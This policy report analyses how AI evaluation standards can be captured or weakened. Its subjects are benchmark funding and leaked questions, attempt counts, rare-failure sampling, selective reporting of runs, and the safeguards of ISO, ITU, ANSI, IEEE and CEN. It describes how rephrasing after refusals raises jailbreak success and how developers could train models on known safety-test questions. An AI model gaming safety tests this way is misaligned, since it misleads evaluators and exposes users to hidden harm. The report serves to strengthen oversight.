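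A developer that pays for an evaluation doesn't always get a good score. The research group Epoch AI discloses on its page about a mathematics benchmark, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, that xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4. The model scored 2 percent, though connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems and Epoch AI generally marked those as wrong. Epoch AI had not signed a confidentiality agreement and says it publishes results however the model performs.

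OpenAI funded the same benchmark and has exclusive access to some of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on them. An evaluator could check by comparing the scores of OpenAI's models on those problems with their scores on equally hard problems that OpenAI has not seen. Secrecy matters for safety tests too, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to refuse exactly those.

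An average score can hide the most important result. Suppose a chatbot refuses 99 percent of harmful requests in nine categories and 60 percent in the tenth, which covers biological weapons. Its average is 95.1 percent, enough to pass a test with a 95 percent threshold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using worst-case statistics to assess risk and averages to describe typical performance.

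### Two clauses that decide a result

Suppose a standard includes the clause "the tester shall give the model one attempt at each task". The clause keeps costs down and treats every model alike. If a model completes each harmful task in the test in 2 percent of independent attempts, it will on average complete 2 percent of the tasks when given one attempt at each. Given 100 attempts at each, it will on average complete 87 percent of them at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

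If the standard fails any model that completes more than 10 percent of the tasks, raising the number of attempts from five to six can change the result. The model's expected score is 9.6 percent with five attempts and 11.4 percent with six, so it would typically pass with five and fail with six, even though the questions and the pass mark stay the same.

The right number of attempts depends on who might cause the harm. A hacker can run malicious code, see that it fails and ask for another version, so 100 attempts may be realistic. Someone who cannot tell a working recipe for a poison from a useless one gains less from asking again. If a patient follows a model's medical advice straight away, the first attempt is the one that counts. An expert who argues for one attempt in a hacking test should therefore have to explain why an attacker would stop there.

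The second example concerns rare failures. If a model fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A tester who runs 300 trials has a 74 percent chance of seeing none. At a million relevant uses a day, the same model would fail about 1,000 times a day.

A second clause might say that "the developer may repeat the test if technical problems affect the results". This is reasonable, since connections do fail. Epoch AI, for example, retried some of its requests to Google's Gemini models at least ten times. But the developer might be allowed to decide what counts as a technical problem and to submit only the final run. With up to three runs of 300 trials each, it would then have a 98 percent chance of getting at least one with no dangerous failures. It could truthfully report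 that the model had none in a 300-trial test.

SC 42 could guard against this in its planned chatbot test by requiring testers to report every run, including the discarded ones. The report could also state that 300 clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent.

### Tests that age faster than standards

FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, shows how quickly a test can become too easy. The best model scored about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

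Tier 4 stopped being useful as a test fourteen months after its launch. If an ISO/IEC committee had started a standard based on it the day it launched and taken the usual 24 to 36 months, it would publish the standard in July 2027 at the earliest, ten months too late. Even the faster route for specifications from outside groups, which takes six to nine months, would have left only five to eight months in which the test was still useful.

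Safety tests may become outdated faster or slower than mathematics problems. Once every product passes a test of safeguards, the standard has become lenient even though nobody changed it. A company that benefits from this only has to find reasons to oppose a revision, which is easy in bodies that work by consensus. There is no known case of a company doing this in AI testing, and it would be hard to distinguish from honest caution.

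Certificates have a similar problem. According to ITU, models now update weekly, so certificates that auditors issue once a year soon go stale.

Benchmarks also contain mistakes that need quick correction, and OpenAI, the company with the closest ties to FrontierMath, helped to improve that benchmark. When OpenAI tested its models on it, the company found more errors than expected, henry reports. Epoch AI then used two AI models to flag suspect problems and asked mathematicians to check them. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems across all tiers. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed seven of the original 50.

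Epoch AI had already made other changes without an outside ballot. In November 2025 it gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem, because they kept running out. In January 2026 it fixed a faulty grader for a problem that only OpenAI's models had solved. A grader that rejects right answers needs fixing whoever gains, though a correction that raises the scores of the benchmark's funder may look suspicious. Epoch AI published the change and named the models, so readers can judge it for themselves.

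### Fixing the procedure and changing the test

A standard doesn't have to contain the test questions. It can set rules for good testing and leave the questions to people who can replace them quickly. Paskov and colleagues propose four criteria for such rules:

- Internal validity: the result reflects what the model did in the test, and not a flaw in the method.
- External validity: the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test.
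- Reproducibility: the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.
- Portability: other organisations can run the test on their own equipment.

The network's guide notes that the EU's Code of Practice already requires the first three. They would catch much of the manipulation in the examples above. Under internal validity, a tester could not use 300 trials as evidence that a model is free of one-in-1,000 failures. External validity would require a tester to justify testing a single attempt when a criminal could make 100. A clean result picked from the best of three runs would often fail to reproduce.

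However, none of the four criteria determines which hazards to test or how much risk to accept. A test of trivial hazards with a low pass mark can be valid, reproducible and portable. Standardizing the procedure would therefore leave fewer opportunities for capture and focus the argument on hazards and thresholds, which outsiders can follow more easily than a dispute about harnesses.

Epoch AI's successor to Tier 4 shows how stable rules can work with a new test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems and gave every model the same published harness and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent, and the other four models solved none. The report covers every problem, whereas announcements of AI successes often leave out the failures and give readers "a numerator without a denominator". Even a fixed budget isn't neutral, because it buys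 more work from a model that is cheap to run.

Somebody still has to decide when to replace a test. Paskov and colleagues suggest a group of vetted independent researchers within the EU's institutions, who would update the standards about once a year. They acknowledge that companies could capture this group too, and that having standards could create a false sense of security. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) also favours letting tests and best practice advance in parallel with longer-term standards. This makes technical sense, but it would suit the forum's members especially well if they kept control of the tests and best practice.

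### Does weak legal force protect a test?

Most AI tests are voluntary, so companies gain less by capturing them. A company has little reason to pay engineers to attend meetings just to soften a test it can ignore. This may be the best explanation for why no cases of capture have been proven so far, but the incentive would grow as soon as a regulator or a large buyer made a test compulsory.

The protection is incomplete even now. Abdu and Jacobs point out that evaluations serve as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation. A developer that passes a lenient voluntary test can show the result to customers, or to legislators deciding whether to require a stricter one.

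## Which procedural safeguards have worked?

Here, a safeguard counts as having worked only if a documented case shows that it changed an outcome, such as a text's wording, approval or legal effect. The strongest evidence is for rules that let informed objectors stop a draft before publication. There is much less evidence that rules about who sits on a committee, which reformers often prefer, have changed a standard.

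### Who sits on the committee

The broadest rules are the six principles that a WTO committee adopted in 2000: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. They have helped decide at least one dispute, in which Mexico argued that the United States should base its "dolphin-safe" label for tuna on a standard from an international conservation agreement. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, partly because countries could join the agreement only by invitation, so it was not open enough to produce an international standard. That reasoning would not help against a skewed AI test from ISO or the ITU, because any country can join either body.

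American rules are more specific. ANSI accredits the organisations that write American National Standards, and ANSI (2025) forbids anyone to dominate the work "by reason of superior leverage, strength, or representation". Committees sort their members into categories such as producers, users and general interest. No category should make up more than a third of a committee working on a safety standard, or a majority of any other committee.

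These limits are flexible and weakly enforced. ANSI calls them the historical criteria and can approve a different formula. The prescribed remedy for an unbalanced committee is outreach to the missing groups. Nobody has to test for dominance unless an affected party complains in writing.

No known case shows the one-third limit changing a standard. It might not even have stopped the steel makers who packed the NFPA meeting in 1980, since their recruits made up less than a third of the voters.

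ANSI's disclosure rules may be more useful. Anyone with an interest in a standard can ask for each committee member's affiliation and category, and the organisation normally has to classify consultants by the employer or sponsor they represent. Such a rule could have settled whether industry has a majority on Europe's AI committee. But ANSI's requirements cover only American National Standards, so they don't apply to the European committee or to SC 42, even though ANSI provides SC 42's secretariat. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found that balance has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply it in very different ways.

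IEEE's rule against dominance has a better record. IEEE suspended the 802.20 group, replaced its officers and, from July 2007, gave each organisation one vote regardless of how many people it sent, so a company could not gain votes by bringing extra consultants who declared their ties to it. IEEE approved the standard in June 2008, but there is no evidence that these changes affected its text.

The EU took a different approach in 2022, when it amended its law on standards. When the Commission requests a standard, only representatives of national bodies may now decide whether to accept the request, start work items and adopt the result. The main target was ETSI, where companies vote directly. The AI Act has not really tested this rule, because the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, where national bodies already had the deciding votes. They used those votes in January 2026 to reject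 the first draft on quality management. Companies can still take part through national delegations, some of which Microsoft employees have led.

The EU also helps fund four groups, which represent workers, consumers, environmental interests and small businesses. One of them leads a working group on the AI standards, but nobody has publicly traced a changed clause to any of the four. That may be because the European Trade Union Confederation and the other participants have to keep ongoing projects confidential. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute has a fund to help consumers take part, but it does not require standards developers to pay consumers' costs (ANSI, 2025).

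### Stopping a draft

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". This definition let the working group hold back the NSA's ciphers, which would have advanced after the second ballot under a simple two-thirds rule.

Appeals have been a less effective safeguard. A participating member (P-member) can appeal against a committee's decision to the parent committee, and then to the management boards of ISO and IEC. All four appeals over Office Open XML failed, as did both of Carlon's appeals within NFPA. In each case the organisation reviewed its own procedure and found it adequate. Intel and Motorola had more success at IEEE, where the board examined who was voting as well as whether the votes were valid.

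The ITU's slower approval route, TAP, had its clearest recent success when it stopped Study Group 11 from approving draft requirements for a global registry of phone identity numbers, which would help countries detect counterfeits. In April 2026 the ITU asked governments whether the group could consider the draft for approval, and gave them until 2 July to reply (ITU, 2026). Fewer than 70 percent of the replies were in favour, so the group could not approve it, the ITU announced later in July (ITU, 2026). The announcement doesn't name the governments that refused or give their reasons.

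According to ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting* (2026), the group still approved three other texts under TAP in March, including one on registers for checking phone identities. It turned a fourth into a technical report, which is not a Recommendation.

This is better evidence for TAP than the face recognition dispute, in which the study group dropped the text before any formal consultation. It also shows that a minority of governments can block a text under TAP, possibly for commercial or political reasons. If 20 governments reply, seven can stop a text that the other 13 want.

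Getting a text onto the slower route is a separate problem because changing routes requires consensus, so the text's supporters can resist the move. The clause with this requirement appears in a draft amendment to the ITU's rules from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT, 2022).

ITU's *Resolution 40* (2024) would give some help to anyone objecting to an AI test. Its list of policy matters includes safety of life, competitive markets, and texts whose scope is in doubt, such as those on performance requirements. The resolution does not mention AI, but a government could reasonably argue that a safety test for chatbots fits one of these descriptions.

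### Two supporters or two countries?

For several years, ITU members have argued over who must support a new work item before a study group can start it. The United States complained that many proposals reflected one country's interests and concerned systems that only that country would use. It also wanted groups to deal with existing work before considering new proposals, which would make it harder to fill an agenda with them.

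A draft from ITU (2024) records that Britain and Canada wanted supporters from four countries. Several European states then suggested three as a compromise, which Britain, Canada and the United States supported. The European states also pointed out that ISO and IEC require at least four active national bodies to commit experts to a project. The editor's text reduced the number of countries to two.

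*Proposal for the revised text of Rec. ITU-T A.1* (2024), from China Telecom and China's industry ministry (MIIT), argued that a proposal to start new work should need support from two members, from any country. Its main argument was that support only gets a proposal considered, while the decision to start work depends on consensus in the meeting. It argued that more conditions would discourage contributors without improving that decision.

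At a meeting in January 2026, nine participants supported each side, according to ITU's *Draft Report of RG-WM meeting* (2026). Canada, the United States, Sweden, Australia, Japan, Nokia, Ericsson, Broadcom and Apple wanted to require two countries. China, Russia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Nigeria, Huawei, China Telecom and China Mobile wanted to require two members from anywhere. The meeting kept the second version for the time being. The resulting *Determination* (ITU, 2026) requires "at least two different members".

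In April the ITU sent the draft to governments and drew their attention to the dispute (ITU, 2026). The circular set a deadline of 20 January 2027 for replies, but the ITU now lists the deciding meeting for 11 to 15 January, before that deadline (ITU, 2026). Because the draft is under the Traditional Approval Process (TAP), one government at the meeting can block it. The existing rules would then stay in force, and according to China Telecom and MIIT, the 2019 version had no minimum number of supporters.

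A rule requiring supporters from two countries would have affected some of the ITU's AI texts, including its tests of AI agents and generative AI. All the recorded supporters of those tests were Chinese, so the projects would have needed a foreign partner. But a multinational could easily provide one through a subsidiary. The ITU has counted Futurewei, a Huawei subsidiary, as American, so the two companies might have met the requirement together. A university in a small country could find the rule harder to meet than Huawei would.

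### Making people disclose

Patent disclosure rules have changed an outcome, but only after the standard was published. Qualcomm took part in the joint ITU and ISO/IEC group that wrote the H.264 video standard without disclosing two relevant patents. In 2008 a US appeals court ruled that Qualcomm could not enforce those patents against products that follow the standard.

Such cases are hard to prove. The same year, another American court overturned a Federal Trade Commission decision that the chip designer Rambus had deceived a standards body about its patents on computer memory. The court ruled that the Commission had not shown the body would otherwise have chosen a different technology. This report uses a similar test for capture, which would be easier to meet if standards bodies kept records of the alternatives they rejected.

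Patent disclosure rules vary in strictness. ANSI only encourages participants to point out essential patents. Under the ITU's draft working methods, chairs must ask about patents at every meeting and record any positive answers. For AI tests, a more useful rule would require disclosure of who paid for a benchmark and which developers have seen its questions.

Open archives, such as the ITU's public lists of papers, have exposed possible problems more often than they have led to fixes. There is no known case of a regular public archive leading to a change in a text. The leak of the face recognition drafts may have led to one, but the ITU had not chosen to publish those drafts.

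Publicity can also make delegates less independent, as the public anger at Lenovo over 5G codes suggests.

### The record so far

| Safeguard | Route of capture | Where tried | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO's openness principle | Closed membership | Tuna labels, 2012 | US did not have to follow the standard | Years of litigation |
| ANSI's balance limits | Domination by one industry | No documented test | Unproven | Time spent recruiting members |
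| IEEE's dominance rule and votes by organisation | Packing, hidden affiliations | 802.20 | New officers and voting; standard approved | Suspension that helped a rival standard |
| ISO/IEC consensus | Bloc votes, approval by default | NSA ciphers | Project cancelled | Possible loss of sound ciphers; another subcommittee published standards for using them |
| Right of appeal | Breaches of procedure | Office Open XML | All four appeals failed | Delay |
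| ITU's TAP consultation | Quick approval of texts few have read | Phone registry, 2026 | Not approved | A minority can block |
| Switch to TAP | The same | Face recognition | Text dropped, perhaps partly because of the switch | Similar work continued at IEEE and in other ITU texts |
| Supporters from two countries | Filling the agenda | Not adopted | None yet | Harder for members with few foreign partners |
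| Patent disclosure | Hidden patents | H.264 | Two patents unenforceable against users of the standard | Too many declarations |
| EU's 2022 rule | Company votes at ETSI | Not tested by the AI Act | Unproven | Companies lose deciding votes |
| European enquiry vote | Weak or skewed drafts | Quality management for AI | Draft rejected, then revised | Months of delay |
| Funded seats | Outlasting poorer groups | Europe's AI committee | Leadership posts; no clause traced | Public money |
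| Open archives | Hidden changes and votes | 3GPP and the ITU | Exposure, but no known change to a text | Political pressure on delegates |

The safeguard worked in the European enquiry vote, but that doesn't prove anyone had tried to capture the draft, because a vote can also stop a text that is merely poor. The same is true of the phone registry.

When a safeguard stopped a draft, somebody had noticed a problem, had the standing to object and objected before publication. The cryptographers at SC 27 met all three conditions. The researchers who found the weakness in the NSA's random number generator were too late and had no vote. Carlon had standing but won too late to correct the Code.

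If an appeal against an AI test takes two years to succeed, it might correct a test that nobody uses any more, after developers have already sold products certified under it.

### Testing the safeguards on a red-teaming clause

Suppose SC 42 turned its planned guidance on red teaming into a standard with binding requirements, and a developer proposed this clause: "When the model refuses a prompt, the tester shall go on to the next prompt." The clause saves time and sounds neutral, but the test would understate how often a persistent user gets a harmful answer. If a model gives a harmful answer to 5 percent of attempts, the test would find a success rate of 5 percent. Someone who makes up to 20 attempts, rephrasing the request after each refusal, would succeed 64 percent of the time if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.95²⁰).

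That clause would benefit almost every developer. A second clause, "the tester shall use only typed prompts", would mainly benefit a developer whose model is easy to fool with images. The safeguards would treat the two clauses differently.

At the proposal stage, the project would need 33 votes if all 49 P-members took part. The limit to typed prompts would probably appear in the scope, where rivals could see it and ask their national bodies to object. The clause on refusals would not have been written yet. A rule requiring support from several countries would not stop either clause, because a large developer can find supporters in many countries.

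In the working group, the developer's rivals would probably challenge the typed-prompt clause but would have little reason to challenge the refusals clause. A balance limit might help by bringing in hospitals, insurers or security researchers, who have more reason to ask what a persistent attacker would do. The limit would work only if the group counted all model developers as one category. If it counted some of them as "users" because they also buy AI, developers could still hold most of the seats.

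Disclosing supporters' employers would show whether several supporters of a clause worked for the same company, but not whether honest supporters all shared an interest in lenient tests.

Europe's AI committee has a procedure that would make it harder for an editor to ignore an objection. The editor circulates a revised draft with answers to the comments, and experts can then ask the group to reconsider an answer. ETUC reports that for the draft on transparency and human oversight, the revised version went out in December, requests were due by 4 January, and the group reviewed them on 7 and 9 January. Experts could use this procedure to catch an editor who dropped an agreed sentence about rephrasing prompts, but only if they checked the revised draft. The deadline fell just after the holidays, which favours organisations that pay people to check drafts.

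In the committee ballot, seventeen no votes would stop the draft if every P-member voted, but many national bodies would have no red-teaming expert and might approve both clauses by default. The definition of consensus gives objectors a better chance, because a few well-informed delegations could argue that serious opposition remained even if two-thirds voted in favour. They would need to explain why the refusal clause made the test misleading, much as the cryptographers did with the ciphers' safety margins.

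**Public comment.** This stage would take place only if SC 42 chose a full International Standard over a Technical Specification. An independent researcher would be most likely to catch the refusal clause here. ANSI's rules for American standards would make an objection harder to ignore, because they require the standards developer to answer each objector in writing, with reasons, and to report unresolved objections to the voting members, who can change their votes. They also require another round of public comment for substantive changes.

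An appeal would probably fail, because neither clause breaks a procedural rule. If CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard to support the EU AI Act, the Commission could refuse to cite it, as it rejected the ISO management standard for the Act's quality management requirements. That review would be a good opportunity to catch the refusal clause, but it would protect only the EU.

ANSI also lets a party harmed by a standard ask for the standard to be withdrawn at any time. An international version of this rule would suit AI tests, because a reviewer could show by experiment that rephrased prompts had made an old test too easy to pass.

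At the ITU, the same draft would normally take the fast approval route. If anybody read it in time and submitted a substantive comment, the experts would have to look at the clause again. The Traditional Approval Process (TAP) would give governments longer to review the draft, but they would still be more likely to object to a controversial subject than to a sentence about refusals.

Only independent experts, buyers or a regulator would have much reason to oppose the refusal clause. Adding public comment and independent reviewers would therefore be more useful for AI evaluation standards than counting how many countries the supporters come from.

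### Current reform proposals

The United States Studies Centre recommends that standards bodies publish more about votes, proposals and how much each participant contributes. It also suggests more online participation, live translation, and government incentives for universities and civil society to take part. Better records would help researchers test claims of capture. The main objection is that they could expose participants to the kind of pressure Lenovo faced. Publishing rejected wording and the reasons for rejecting it, without always naming the delegates, would give reviewers much of what they need at lower risk.

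Some similar ideas have met resistance at the ITU. Broadcom proposed that the ITU record all meetings and give registered participants access to the recordings. Members worried about the cost, suggested recording only meetings that take decisions, and asked the secretariat to check the legal implications. A recording could show that a chair misreported an agreement, but delegates who know they are being recorded may bargain outside the meeting.

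South Africa wanted members from developing countries to be able to take part online in final decisions, because many can't afford to travel. Most members at the January meeting sympathised but did not agree to the proposal, noting that policies set by higher ITU bodies might prevent it. Members can already take part online in many sessions, including the opening and closing plenaries of Study Group 11's March 2026 meeting. However, this is of limited use to members who can't travel, because delegates must still be in Geneva for final decisions.

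Other ITU proposals would remove inactive people and projects. One would have dismissed chairs, rapporteurs and editors who missed two meetings in a row without notice. China Telecom and MIIT objected that some groups meet very often, that a work item can have up to five editors, and that online attendance is hard to record. These practical objections are fair, but when a group relies on absent editors, one active company may end up controlling the draft.

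The current draft of the working methods would normally end a project that had received no contribution for 18 months. This would remove abandoned proposals but not those whose sponsors want to keep a place on the agenda. In March, Study Group 11 reviewed its three stale items and updated all of them after receiving new contributions.

Standards bodies also need safeguards for changing their own rules. Contreras (2019), discussing a dispute over IEEE's patent policy, points out that many bodies use very different procedures for technical standards and internal policies. A company that fails to win a clause in a standard could try to change the voting or patent rules instead, where the usual protections may be weaker. In the ITU's dispute over supporters, at least, governments have the same power to object as they do with a technical text under TAP.

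### Safeguards that keep rivals out

Some measures that governments present as protection against capture mainly exclude competitors. The EU's 2022 rule has the legitimate aim of protecting decisions about European law from foreign companies, but it also takes votes away from companies with useful expertise, even if they have done nothing wrong. Those companies can still contribute to drafts.

American export controls limited participation in standards work, partly by accident. After the United States restricted dealings with Huawei in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could discuss technology with its engineers at standards meetings, and some held back. Huawei could still attend most meetings, so the uncertainty reduced American influence more than Chinese influence. In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed companies to share certain technology with Huawei for standards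 work without a licence. In September 2022 it extended the permission to cover other companies on its export control list.

The United States Studies Centre wants governments to tell experts more clearly which civilian technologies with military uses they may discuss. This would be better than leaving each company's lawyers to guess, but broad instructions could still keep engineers from explaining the flaws in a rival's proposal.

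Private companies can also use safeguards to cause delay. Qualcomm accused Intel and Motorola of using IEEE's appeals to delay a competing standard, and a developer could postpone an AI test indefinitely by demanding perfect balance. Deadlines for appeals would limit this, as would requiring objectors to propose different wording or explain what evidence would change their minds.

An AI red-teaming group would have more reason for secrecy than most standards committees, because some test prompts could help people build weapons or attack computer networks. But it could restrict access to those prompts without excluding anyone from the discussion of how many attempts to make, what counts as a failure and which results to report.
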